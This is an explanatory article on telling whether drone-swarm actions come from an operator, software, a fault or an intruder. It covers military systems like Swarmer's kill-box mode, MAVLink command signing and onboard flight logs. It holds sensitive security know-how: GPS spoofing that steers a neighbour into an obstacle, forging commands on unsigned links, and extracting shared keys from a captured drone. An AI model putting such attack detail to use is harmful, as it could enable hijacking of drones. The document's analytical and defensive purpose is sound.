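# Telling whether a drone swarm acts on its own or under a human operator

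## How a swarm is commanded, and what "acting on its own" means

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, controlled by remote command, onboard software or both. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another while they carry out a task. Armed forces want swarms mainly to reduce the number of people they need, since one operator (the person who gives the orders during a mission) can direct many aircraft at once. Designers of swarms for deliveries and for search and rescue have the same goal.

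When one pilot flies one drone, it is usually clear who turned it left. It is harder to tell when one operator gives a general order to a dozen drones and their software works out the rest, because a left turn may then come from the operator, an order given an hour earlier, an onboard calculation, a broken sensor or an intruder. Attribution of control means establishing which of these was responsible for what a drone did. This job tends to fall to the developers, the firms and laboratories that build the parts of the system, and whether they can do it depends first on how orders reach the drones.

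There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it broadly as two or more robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian software firm Swarmer, uses a much narrower definition, which Kryzhanivska reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026). He says that every drone in a swarm knows everything about the others and can make decisions without a leader. Both definitions exclude the drones in a light show, which fly fixed routes and never interact. They also exclude the aircraft in a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which the press called a swarm. Verbruggen points out in *Drone swarms* (2021) that those aircraft were under remote control, several at a time.

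### From the operator to the motors

In ordinary remote flight, the operator uses a computer called a ground station to send commands to the drone by radio or, for some drones in Ukraine, through a fibre-optic cable. A program on the drone, called the autopilot, carries out each command. If the operator commands a quadcopter to go north, the autopilot tilts it northwards and adjusts the rotors to keep its height. Most drones can also do a few things by themselves, such as avoiding an obstacle or returning to base, so even a drone with an operator will sometimes move without a command.

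A swarm also needs links between the drones. These matter for control because drones close together can often still communicate when jamming has cut them off from the ground station. But traffic between drones can also overload the network. A Ukrainian officer said in To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, that this happened at one stage with drones running Swarmer's software.

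There may also be more software between the operator's order and the rotors. The Pentagon has run a contest for orchestrators, programs that turn an operator's general order into instructions for each drone. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology describes operator interfaces that use large language models to make it easier for people to say what they want many aircraft to do. It also describes a mission computer that sits above the autopilot and may run AI whose output engineers cannot fully predict. In that case, the autopilot must be able to bypass the mission computer, and extra logic monitors that computer and determines when to bypass it. A drone that suddenly changes course might therefore be following its AI or the safety program that has just cut the AI off.

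### Who passes the order on

Under centralised control, one machine gives each drone its task, and the drones cooperate only through that machine. Depending on one machine makes the swarm fragile, but it also helps investigators, because that machine can keep a copy of every instruction.

Hierarchical control divides command among several leaders. ArduPilot's *SWARM Interface*, a documentation page from an open-source autopilot project, describes a version in which one drone leads and the others hold numbered positions around it. A follower can in turn lead a smaller swarm. A follower may therefore turn because of a change made two or three aircraft up the chain, and the person who set the top leader's course may never have sent that follower a command.

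In a distributed swarm, the control program runs separately on every drone. The American firm Apium sells such software, and the defence publisher Janes quotes its claim that each vehicle can make independent decisions with its neighbours without a constant uplink. People still command these swarms, in at least two ways. They can broadcast one order to the whole group and leave each drone to work out its part. Raytheon BBN did roughly this in a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person ran 130 robots. The company's lead told Popular Science, in *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, that the operator dealt with the robots as a collective, not as individuals. An operator can also choose from a library of behaviours that engineers wrote beforehand. The US military's Golden Horde programme tried a similar library in December 2020 with two weapons, which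 bombed the wrong target.

Real systems mix these arrangements. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) distinguish direct control, where a person pilots one drone and the rest form up around it, from indirect control, where a person sets a goal, for instance by marking an area on a map for the swarm to patrol. They note that both can run at the same time. An operator might steer the formation while software, following a goal set that morning, chooses which drone returns to recharge.

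### The cycle inside a distributed swarm

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, break the working of a distributed swarm into four steps, which every drone repeats throughout the flight:

1. It reads its sensors, such as GPS and motion sensors, to find its own position and speed.
2. It exchanges these figures with other members of the swarm.
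3. It computes the differences: how far away each neighbour is, and how fast the gap is changing.
4. It works out its own steering command from those differences and its goals.

The steering command has to serve three goals that often conflict. The drone should move towards the destination, keep clear of obstacles and other drones, and stay with the group. The control program computes a velocity for each goal and combines them, which in simplified form gives

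steering = a × (towards the destination) + b × (away from obstacles and neighbours) + c × (back towards the group)

where a, b and c are weights. Engineers tune the weights before the flight. The operator may never see them, yet they settle which way a drone turns when the goals disagree.

Yao and colleagues simulated five drones on a delivery flight. While drone 5 was passing an obstacle on the right, they falsified the GPS signal of drone 4, which drifted away to the right. The gap between the two drones widened, so drone 5's program added a pull back towards drone 4. That pull outweighed the push away from the obstacle, and drone 5 flew into it. Position errors of 5 or 10 metres were enough, and many defences ignore errors that small because ordinary GPS is no more accurate. Nobody had interfered with drone 5, its sensors and program worked as designed, and no operator had told it to turn.

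The team's better search tool found a weakness of this type in 60.2% of cases with one well-known control algorithm and 86.5% with another. These rates come from simulated swarms and assume an attacker who knows the route, the obstacle and the algorithm, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work in the field. The mechanism, in which one drone's error makes another drone turn, follows directly from steps 2 and 3.

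Drones can move in ways nobody commanded even without an attacker. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones that hover 100 metres apart with instructions to be 50 metres apart. They fly towards each other at 10 metres per second, reach the right distance still moving, overshoot, back off and overshoot again. If they can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, the gap swings between 40 and 60 metres. At half that acceleration, it swings between 30 and 70 metres. The cause is a number in a settings file, but an observer might think a pilot was fidgeting with the controls.

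### One mission, several answers

A mission has at least four functions: navigation, formation, target selection and weapon release. A swarm may perform some of these on its own and others under an operator, so it makes little sense to ask whether the swarm as a whole is autonomous. For each function, one can ask who gave the last decisive input, and when. An input is decisive if a different one would have changed the action.

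The command a drone receives often comes from software, so the last human input has to be considered separately. For purposes of attribution, a drone acts on its own in whatever that input left open. Suppose an operator draws an area on a map and orders an attack on any enemy position inside it, and half an hour later a drone bombs a trench. The operator chose the area and the kind of target, but not the trench, the drone or the moment of attack.

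Military writing also distinguishes between a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop, who supervises a system that goes ahead unless stopped. Saffre and colleagues use a similar pair of terms from human-factors research, management by consent and management by exception, and cite a finding that operators perform better under management by exception. But management by exception makes events harder to reconstruct, because there is no timestamped approval message, and a supervisor who chose not to object leaves the same trace as one who was looking elsewhere or whose radio had failed.

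The term "human in the loop" doesn't specify which functions the human controls. At a US live-fire test in Florida, one operator directed three attack drones with software from the American firm Auterion. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation and formation. The operator was therefore in the loop for weapon release but hardly involved in much of the flying.

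### Pasika, Swarmer and Spider's Web

Pasika ("apiary"), made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, Ukraine, shows how mixed control looks in war. David Hambling's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Forbes, 2025) describes how it works. The operator assigns zones on a map before launch, and the drones fly there by themselves without getting in each other's way. The operator can then switch between their video feeds, take over any drone and pick targets. Some drones carry another company's guidance unit for the final approach. The operator locks the unit on to the target, and it steers the drone to impact. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an Economist article in The Straits Times, adds that the drones circle over their zone, in radio contact with one another, until the order to strike arrives. The article counts Pasika among Ukraine's swarming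 systems, although Sine's founders insist that it is not an autonomous swarm.

Pasika can also send a scout on a pre-programmed course in radio silence, and send heavy bombers against buildings that someone identified earlier. On those missions, the last human input may come before take-off.

Swarmer's software leaves more to the drones. In a mission that the officer quoted by the Wall Street Journal called common, a scout drone flies with two small bombers. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once they have spotted an enemy position. The scout maps the route, and the software determines which bomber releases its bombs and when. Three people run the mission, which would otherwise need nine.

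Other accounts of the same product place the human input at different stages. Alex Fink, Swarmer's US chief executive, says in Barchart's *Swarmer Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* that in some earlier missions the software flew the drones to the target area and back while a pilot handled the attack. In later missions, operators marked targets on the scout's video and the system chose the drone for each. "That was not a decision for the operator to make," Fink said. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes an option in which the operator judges that an area contains no civilians or friendly troops and draws a "kill box" around it on a map, and the drones select their own targets inside.

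| Function | Pasika, ordinary strike | Swarmer, targets marked on video | Swarmer, kill box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Software, to a zone the operator chose before launch | Software | Software |
| Formation | Software keeps the drones apart | Software | Software |
| Target selection | Operator, live | Operator, live; software assigns the drone | Software, inside an area the operator drew earlier |
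| Weapon release | Operator orders the strike; a guidance unit may finish it | Operator orders the strike; software picks the bomber and the moment | Software, under the operator's earlier order |

To tell who picked a drone's target, an investigator needs to know which mode its software was in, not just the software's name, because the mode can change from one flight to the next. Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately makes the decision to pull the trigger. That is a fair description of the marked-target missions, but in a kill box it is true only if pulling the trigger can mean authorising an attack on something nobody has yet seen.

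Accounts also differ on whether the operator can still step in. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists aborting the mission among the operator's powers. Kupriienko has said that intervention becomes impossible with a swarm, unlike with a single drone. He may mean only that the operator can't correct one drone mid-manoeuvre, in which case the operator could still abort the mission. But a developer who wants to claim a human on the loop would have to show that the abort order could arrive in time.

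Sources also disagree about how often this happens. In MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fink put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, across nearly 50 units. Yet RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast of the London defence institute, holds that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. He prefers the label "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". They differ partly over what counts as a swarm, since Tollast had already told the Journal that Swarmer's operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm. Fink's total may also include flights without autonomy. Swarmer sells a basic operating system that provides encryption, messaging and video but, in Fink's words, no autonomy, and his total does not separate flights using that system from flights using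 the full one. Small groups of drones with some shared decision-making do seem to be used in combat, but Fink's total is weak evidence of how often.

Operation Spider's Web shows the reverse, a mass of drones with little or no swarm. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones that its agents had smuggled close by in wooden sheds on lorries. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* puts their number at 117. They struck together, but each reportedly had its own pilot, and *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, treats the raid as an example of coordination rather than machine autonomy. It is less clear how much each drone did on its own. Scientific American mentions that each had a vision-based autonomy system and a preprogrammed target, and Tollast calls the drones partially autonomous. Having one pilot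 per drone rules out a shared decision by the swarm, but it doesn't establish whether the pilot or the software was steering in the last seconds.

### Who built which part

Several companies usually develop a swarm. The aircraft maker builds the vehicle and often chooses its autopilot. The swarm-software firm writes the program that coordinates the drones. A model supplier may provide an AI model, such as the language model in the operator's interface. The integrator makes the parts work together. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, Swarmer plans to supply the coordination software for a kit that intercepts incoming drones and integrate it with aircraft from X-Drone, terminal guidance from NORDA Dynamics and threat sensors from Karadag Technologies.

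Each company can normally see little beyond its own part. The aircraft maker knows how its vehicle responds to a steering command, but may not know why the swarm program issued it. The swarm-software firm can explain how its program weighs the goals, but needs flight records to say what happened in a given minute. Swarmer says in its 2026 investor prospectus that it receives continuous streams of telemetry (readings the drones send back), sensor data and mission feedback. That claim comes from a sales document rather than an audit, and a drone that flies in radio silence or crashes out of range sends nothing for that part of the flight. The model supplier may see the requests to its model if they run through its own servers, but not if the customer runs the model elsewhere. The integrator has the best view of how the parts connect, but whether it ever sees a combat flight depends on the customer.

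The parts also change after delivery. When the Kyiv drone maker Meta Bureau bought Swarmer's software in 2026, it took the full autonomy package for some drones and the basic system for the rest, with the option to upgrade any of them later, even in the field. Two identical aircraft from one production line may therefore differ in whether they can choose a target, so judging what one of them did requires knowing which version it carried that day.

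### An invented case: drone 7

In this invented case, twelve drones search farmland under one operator. They form a distributed swarm, and each flies its own lane. One firm made the aircraft, another made the swarm software, and a third supplies a language model that turns the operator's typed orders into tasks. An integrator put the system together. At 14:02:31, drone 7 leaves its lane and turns towards a lorry. There are five possible causes.

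1. A live command: the operator saw the lorry on the video and sent drone 7 to it a few seconds earlier.
2. A standing instruction, meaning an order or limit that a person set beforehand and the software carries out later. Before take-off the operator had told the swarm to send the nearest drone to any vehicle in the area.
3. A software decision: the operator had asked only for a search for anything unusual, and the software rated the lorry as unusual and gave it to drone 7.
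4. A fault, such as a failing compass that swings the drone off its lane. The lorry merely happens to be in that direction.
5. An intruder, who has sent drone 7 a forged command or is feeding it a false position.

The causes can overlap. A standing order to approach vehicles relies on software to recognise them, so if the object had turned out to be a hay trailer, the software would have made the mistake while following a human order. Orders can range from approaching "any vehicle" to approaching "anything unusual", with progressively more left for the software to determine. The intruder could also have made drone 7 turn by sending a false GPS signal only to drone 6, because drone 7's software, working correctly, would have kept it close to its neighbour.

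## Command messages: how a drone checks who is giving orders

If drone 7 turned towards the lorry because of a live command, that command reached it as a message, usually by radio. A forged command from an intruder would have arrived the same way. The drone can tell the two apart only if the real message contains something a forger could not have written, and many drones don't check for this.

The most widely used open format for these messages is MAVLink (Micro Air Vehicle Link). *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that both dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use it.

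### One command, field by field

Suppose the operator clicks on the lorry and the ground station orders drone 7 to fly there. MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* and *Command Protocol* pages set out the format, which gives a message like this:

| Part of the message | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Sender's system ID and component ID | 255 and 1, the usual numbers for a ground station |
| Message ID | The type of message, here a command with a position |
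| Payload | The order itself: go to this latitude, longitude and altitude |
| Checksum | Two bytes that reveal accidental damage on the way |
| Signature block (optional) | Link number, timestamp and signature |

The sender fills in its own ID. Ground stations normally use a high number such as 255 and vehicles start out as 1, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics*, but these are only settings. The ID therefore doesn't prove who sent the message. The checksum doesn't either, because anyone can calculate it.

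Drone 7 replies with an acknowledgement. An "accepted" reply means that the order was valid and the autopilot will try to carry it out, not that it has done so. If no reply comes, the ground station sends the command again. One type of command message counts these repeat transmissions in a field named "confirmation", which could mislead an investigator because it doesn't show that a person confirmed the order.

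### The signature and the odds of guessing it

MAVLink 1 had no way to authenticate a command. MAVLink 2 lets the sender add a signature, and MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the formula:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

The plus signs mean the sender joins the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 256 bits. A small change to the input changes the output unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. The drone holds the same 32-byte secret key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. An attacker who replaced the lorry's coordinates with those of a farmhouse would need a new signature and couldn't compute it without the key.

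The block adds 13 bytes: one for the link number, six for the timestamp and six for the signature. Six bytes is short for a signature, but it allows 2^48 values, or about 281 trillion, so the chance that one of N random guesses succeeds is roughly N / 2^48. An attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second for an hour would have a chance of about 1 in 78 million. That rate is more than the telemetry radios on small drones can carry, since *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives their top speed as 250 kilobits per second. An investigator can dismiss a lucky guess, but a stolen or badly chosen key is a much greater concern. MAVLink allows a key made from a phrase typed by the user, and such a key is only as hard to guess as the phrase.

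The timestamp stops an attacker from resending a genuine order they recorded earlier. It counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015, and the drone rejects a signed message if its timestamp is older than the last one on the same stream or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. The timestamp is less useful for dating an order because, according to MAVLink, it may differ significantly from real time. Even an accurate timestamp shows only when a machine sent the message, which may be well after a person made the decision.

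### Links without a signature

Signing is optional and off by default in PX4. Turning it on requires changing a setting and loading a key over a USB cable, as PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains. Until the drone has a key, it accepts every message, whatever the setting. On an unsigned link, anyone who can reach the drone by radio or network can give it orders, and the drone can't distinguish those orders from the operator's.

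On 31 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about this, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026). It lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as affected sectors and repeats PX4's recommendation to sign every link except USB. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the national vulnerability database, shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects how easy and how harmful an attack would be, not how often attacks happen. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it issued the advisory.

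Even if a link is unsigned, the radio's own encryption may keep strangers out. Common telemetry radios offer encryption with one fixed key for the whole network, and military radios have stronger protection. But Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) point out in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* that a radio can't stop a captured ground station from sending orders.

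If drone 7's link had neither signatures nor encryption, and the operator denied sending the drone to the lorry, the developer couldn't tell from the message whether the denial was true. Even when signing is on, PX4 always accepts a few types of unsigned message, including reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. These messages aren't orders, but a drone that uses them to avoid collisions may turn in response to unauthenticated information.

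### What a valid signature leaves open

If the link was instead signed and the command to approach the lorry had a valid signature, a holder of the key sent it, but that holder need not have been a person. MAVLink's documentation describes the key as shared between the autopilot and "a ground station or MAVLink API". An API is an interface for other programs, and the documentation also points to instructions for signing messages from Python. A script, a planning program and a language model that turns typed orders into tasks can all send commands through the ground station, which signs them with the same key.

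This matters for two of the five possible causes of drone 7's turn. The operator may have clicked on the lorry, or a planning program on the ground may have rated the lorry as unusual and sent the drone. The command messages in these two cases could be identical except for the timestamp, the sequence number and the signature calculated from them.

The system that Rebolo and colleagues built for the Portuguese army authenticates commands automatically. A small program between the ground-station software and the radio adds an authentication code to each MAVLink command and sends it on. It would therefore authenticate a command from a script in the same way as one from an operator's click.

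A developer could give each source of commands its own key, with one for the manual controls and one for each automated program. The signature would then show whether a command came from the manual controls or from a program, as long as no program could access the manual key. MAVLink permits several keys, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link.

### One key for the swarm or one for each operator

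MAVLink's signing key is symmetric, so anyone who can check a signature can also make one. If twelve drones and a ground station share a key, any of the thirteen machines could produce a valid order that appears to come from the ground station. PX4 keeps the key on a memory card and warns that anyone with physical access to the card can read it, so losing one drone could expose the whole swarm's key.

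*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes MAVLink signing as requiring one key for the whole network, but the official documentation lets developers manage keys separately for each connection. If a drone shares its key only with the ground station, an order with a valid signature came from one of those two machines or from someone who had stolen the key. But the drone's maker couldn't prove to an outsider which machine signed it.

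Public-key signatures remove that ambiguity. Each operator has a private key for making signatures and a public key that can only check them. The drones carry the public keys of all authorised operators. Drone 7 can confirm that an operator signed an order, but neither the drone nor someone who captures it can produce that operator's signature. An investigator can repeat the check months later without access to any secret. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists this benefit as non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot credibly deny their signatures later.

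| Arrangement | Who could have signed a valid order to drone 7, apart from a thief |
|---|---|
| One key for the whole swarm | The ground station or any of the twelve drones |
| A separate shared key for each drone | The ground station or drone 7 |
| A private key for each operator | Whoever, or whatever program, can use that operator's key |

A signature can be checked later only if someone has kept it with the message. The MAVLink project advises developers to strip signatures from telemetry logs so that attackers can't collect them and try to work out the key. This is a sensible security measure, but it destroys the evidence needed for a later check.

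Public-key signatures also take up more of the link. A common type is 64 bytes long, while MAVLink's signatures are six. The military radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested carried only 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits per second, so sending 64 bytes would take at least a tenth of a second. Their system uses public-key signatures for certificates and permits, and shorter codes for ordinary commands. An authority that stays offline gives each machine a certificate linking its name and network address to its public key. A commander then signs permits, each of which lets one machine send certain types of order to another until a set time. The two machines secure the commands with a shared key that lasts for only one session. A permit can therefore show that the commander had put a certain ground station in charge of drone 7 at 14:02, but the certificates identify only machines, so someone still has to find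 out who was operating the station.

The commander can also transfer control from one ground station to another by changing their permits. The team tested this with four computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. They estimated that a transfer took 49 to 87 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 0.97 to 1.84 seconds when the commander's link used the military radio, excluding the time the commander needs to act. During the slowest transfer, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels about 18 metres and may receive an order from a station that the commander has just replaced.

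### Tying an order to a person

An approval step that software can't complete alone would give better evidence of a human decision. One option is a hardware token, a small device that stores a private key and signs only when someone presses its button. The ground station sends the exact order to the token, the operator presses the button to sign it, and the drone acts only on orders with the token's signature. A script that controlled the whole ground station could request a signature but couldn't get one unless someone pressed the button.

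The operator has to do this for every order. A login is much weaker evidence, even one that uses a fingerprint or several factors, because a program may use the session afterwards. An operator's login at 13:00 doesn't establish who sent a command at 14:02. The same problem affects an earlier design that Rebolo and colleagues review, which ties session keys to a user's biometric data.

Two-person approval requires signatures from two tokens on the same order. It protects against one careless or malicious operator and against the theft of a single token. It also takes more time. Rebolo and colleagues found in their review that human approval made control transfers deliberate but added delays and depended on teamwork.

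Both methods have limits. A button press shows that someone was present, but not who, unless the token also requires a PIN or a fingerprint. The operator approves what is on the screen, and a compromised ground station could display the lorry while sending the token the coordinates of a house to sign. A token with its own display reduces that risk. An operator who presses the button thirty times in ten minutes, each time on the software's recommendation, is formally in the loop but may be exercising very little judgment. Two approvers who see the same wrong label on the same video may well make the same mistake.

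If the operator signs a broad order, such as "approach any vehicle in this area", the software still chooses which vehicle to approach.

### Relayed orders and compromised drones

Drones out of the ground station's range can receive orders through other drones. *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (Akram, Markantonakis et al., 2017) describes small drones that pass messages to their neighbours and larger ones that relay them for a group. If each drone checks an order and then authenticates it afresh for the next, the receiving drone can confirm only that its neighbour sent it. Sending the operator's public-key signature with the order lets the receiving drone verify that the operator signed it, no matter which drones carried it.

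That works only while the order stays the same. In a hierarchical swarm, the leader may receive "search this farmland" and then tell drone 7 to fly a particular lane, an instruction no human has signed. The leader can attach the operator's signed order to show its authority, and drone 7 can check that the lane lies within the farmland. But a compromised leader could still send drone 7 anywhere in the farmland, and every signature would be valid.

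Some designs rely even more on the leader. In *Towards Reliable Service Provisioning for Dynamic UAV Clusters in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025), the leader of a cluster combines its members' signatures and checks them in one step. This saves computing, but a failed check doesn't by itself identify the member at fault. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the right machine is using it. In the threat model of *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (2025), an attacker uses a stolen certificate to bring an unregistered drone into the network.

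Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, argue that checking a drone's identity only when it joins isn't enough, because an attacker may compromise it later. They propose that the swarm's manager keep testing the drone by mixing small test tasks, such as a quick flight to a given point, with the real ones. The manager measures how late and how accurately the drone arrives, then updates the probability that it is an insider, a member working for the attacker. In doubtful cases, neighbouring drones add their own trust scores.

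The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Assume that 20% of drones are insiders, as in the team's simulation of 500 drones, and take invented rates at which insiders arrive late in 60% of tests and loyal drones in 10%. After one late arrival, the probability that a drone is an insider is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

A second late arrival raises it to 90%, if the two delays are independent. They may not be, because a loyal drone with a weak battery will be late repeatedly. The approach also assumes that insiders can be detected because they save energy for a later attack. Wang and colleagues compare the cost of different defences, but they don't report how often the method detects an insider or wrongly flags a loyal drone. The method may help an operator decide which drone to isolate, but it is poor evidence of who controlled a drone.

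### Agreement when some drones send false messages

A distributed swarm has no leader for an attacker to take over, but its drones still have to agree on some things, such as which of them should approach the lorry. Consensus protocols let them do so by exchanging messages, and *SwarmRaft* (2025) proposes one for swarms with poor satellite navigation. Agreement becomes much harder if some drones send false messages. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem.

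Three drones can't reliably agree on an order if even one of them sends false messages. Suppose drone A tells drone B to go north, but drone C tells B that A told it to go south. Either C is misreporting the order or A gave two different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which drone to believe.

The classic result is that n drones can reach agreement despite f false ones only if

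n ≥ 3f + 1

Three false drones require a swarm of at least ten, and four require thirteen. A swarm of twelve therefore tolerates three.

To see why, suppose that the drones act on an order once enough of them have confirmed it. The false drones may stay silent, so the swarm can't count on more than n − f confirmations. With twelve drones, three of them false, the swarm can wait for nine. Any two groups of nine share at least six drones, at least three of which are honest. An honest drone won't confirm two conflicting orders, so they can't both get nine confirmations. With four false drones, the swarm could wait for only eight confirmations. Two groups of eight may share just four drones, and these could be the four false ones, confirming both orders.

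Individual signatures help because C can no longer misreport what A sent. If messages also arrive within a known time, the swarm can tolerate more false drones than the formula allows. Jamming can remove that timing guarantee, and then the one-third limit applies again, even with signatures. A single key shared by the whole swarm doesn't help, because any drone can use it to forge messages from any other.

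A drone can count as false even if nobody has touched its software, as drone 4 did in the simulation by Yao and colleagues. Agreement among the drones doesn't make an order genuine either, because all twelve would agree if an intruder with a stolen key sent them the same order.

### Remote ID and DRIP

Police officers and airport staff normally have no access to a swarm's command link, but they can receive Remote ID, a broadcast that aviation rules in the United States and the European Union require from many civilian drones. The broadcast includes an identifier, the drone's position and speed, and the position of its operator or ground station. Some add-on transmitters send the take-off point instead of the operator's position.

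Remote ID could show which drone turned towards the lorry and where the drone's ground station was. The broadcast would be the same whether the operator, a script or the drone's own software had chosen the lorry. All twelve drones would report the same ground station, even if nobody was at it.

The basic broadcast is also easy to fake because it requires no proof of origin. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has addressed this with a group of standards called Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). DRIP derives a drone's identifier from its public key, and the drone signs its broadcasts with the matching private key. A receiver can then check that a broadcast came from a holder of the private key, and authorities can look up the drone's registration. *TBRD* (2025) proposes authenticating the broadcasts with TESLA, an older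 technique in which the sender uses a secret key and reveals it shortly afterwards, when it is too late to forge a message with it.

These methods make it harder for one aircraft to pose as another, but they authenticate the drone's broadcast, not the orders it receives. They are also of little use in war, because an armed force has good reason not to broadcast its operators' locations.

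## Onboard logs: reconstructing a decision after the flight

A valid signature shows that a holder of the key sent an order, but not that drone 7 turned because of it. To establish why it turned, an investigator needs the drone's own record of the flight. The PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots both keep one. PX4's developers aim to record nearly all of the drone's settings and the data its programs exchanged.

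### What PX4 and ArduPilot record

The flight mode is often the best place to start, because it determines where the autopilot gets its instructions. Depending on the mode, the drone responds to the pilot's sticks, flies a stored route, or flies to positions that another computer sends during the flight. ArduPilot calls the last of these Guided mode.

PX4 logs the user's selected mode separately from the active mode. According to PX4's *VehicleStatus (UORB message)*, the two may differ during a failsafe, an automatic response to a problem such as a lost radio link. If the user had selected a search route but the active mode was a return to base, the software turned the drone round. PX4 also logs why the motors were armed, or unlocked. The reasons listed in the definitions published by ROS, a framework for robot software, include a stick movement, a switch on the transmitter, an internal command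 and an external command.

According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, the rest of the file contains sensor readings, stick input, error messages, the autopilot's software version and the drone's settings, with a new entry whenever a setting changes in flight. The swarm software's version appears only if that software's maker adds it.

ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* is a long list of possible entries. These bear most directly on who or what caused an action:

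| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| MODE | The new flight mode and the reason for the change, such as the pilot's transmitter, a ground-station command, a script, a low battery or a lost radio link |
| MAVC | Each MAVLink command the autopilot has just executed, with the sender's system and component numbers and the result |
| CMD and MISE | The steps of the stored mission, and the moment the drone starts each one |
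| ARM | How someone or something armed or disarmed the motors |
| MAV | The state of each link, including lost messages, the last contact with the ground station and whether signing was on |

According to ArduPilot's *RC Input (aka Pilot Input)*, stick positions can arrive as MAVLink messages as well as from a transmitter. A program can send those messages without anyone touching the sticks, so stick input alone doesn't prove that a human was flying.

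### Drone 7's turn in two versions

Suppose that drone 7 runs ArduPilot and started up at 13:40:00, so that its turn at 14:02:31 comes 1,351 seconds into the log. The swarm program runs on a mission computer on board and passes its orders to the autopilot. In the first version, the operator clicks on the lorry, and the invented log reads:

| Seconds since start | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,320.400 | MISE | Start of step 12: fly along the search lane |
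| 1,350.820 | MODE | Guided (mode 4); reason: ground-station command |
| 1,350.821 | MAVC | Command 192 to the lorry's position; sender: system 255, component 1; accepted |
| 1,351.000 | ATT | Desired bank 25 degrees, actual bank 4 degrees |

Command 192 is the order to fly to a given position, and ROS's *VehicleCommand* lists the same number for PX4. ArduPilot logs commands after executing them, so this one appears after the mode change it caused. The last line shows the drone starting to bank. Together the entries link an order sent under the ground station's usual ID number to a turn that began less than a fifth of a second later.

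In the second version, the operator has asked only for a search for anything unusual, and the software picks the lorry:

| Seconds since start | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,347.900 | Swarm program | Object 31, a lorry: "unusual" score 0.83, threshold 0.70 |
| 1,349.200 | Swarm program | Object 31 assigned to drone 7 at 210 metres; next nearest is drone 6 at 340 metres |
| 1,350.820 | MODE | Guided (mode 4); reason: ground-station command |
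| 1,350.821 | MAVC | Command 192 to the lorry's position; sender: system 7, component 191; accepted |
| 1,351.000 | ATT | Desired bank 25 degrees, actual bank 4 degrees |

Both logs record the same reason for the mode change. The mission computer sends its orders in the same format as a ground station, so the autopilot may label them as ground-station commands. An investigator who read only that line would blame the operator. The logs differ in the sender's numbers. System 7 is the drone itself, and in this swarm component 191 is its mission computer.

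Neither autopilot produces the swarm program's two entries by default, so the program's maker has to add them. Without them, the log would show that the mission computer sent the drone to the lorry, but not why. The swarm program should also log the order it was carrying out. If the drone had turned because the operator told the swarm before take-off to approach any vehicle, the autopilot's entries would be the same.

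A failing compass would make the drone change course without a command or a mode change, and ArduPilot logs the difference between the measured and expected headings. A forged command could look just like the operator's, but the MAV entry would at least show whether the link used signatures.

### The sender's number can be wrong

The log may repeat whatever number the sender gave. *MATLAB publish to ROS2 wrong*, a question on a MathWorks user forum, includes a script that orders a PX4 drone to change its mode. The script sets the sender's system and component numbers to 1, the usual number for a vehicle, and also fills in the field that marks the command as external. If those fields were logged, they would contain the values the script's author typed.

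The first log also can't rule out that a planning program on the ground gave the order, because the drone would receive the same message from a program as from a person. To rule that out, the developer needs a log from the ground station that distinguishes a mouse click from a program's request.

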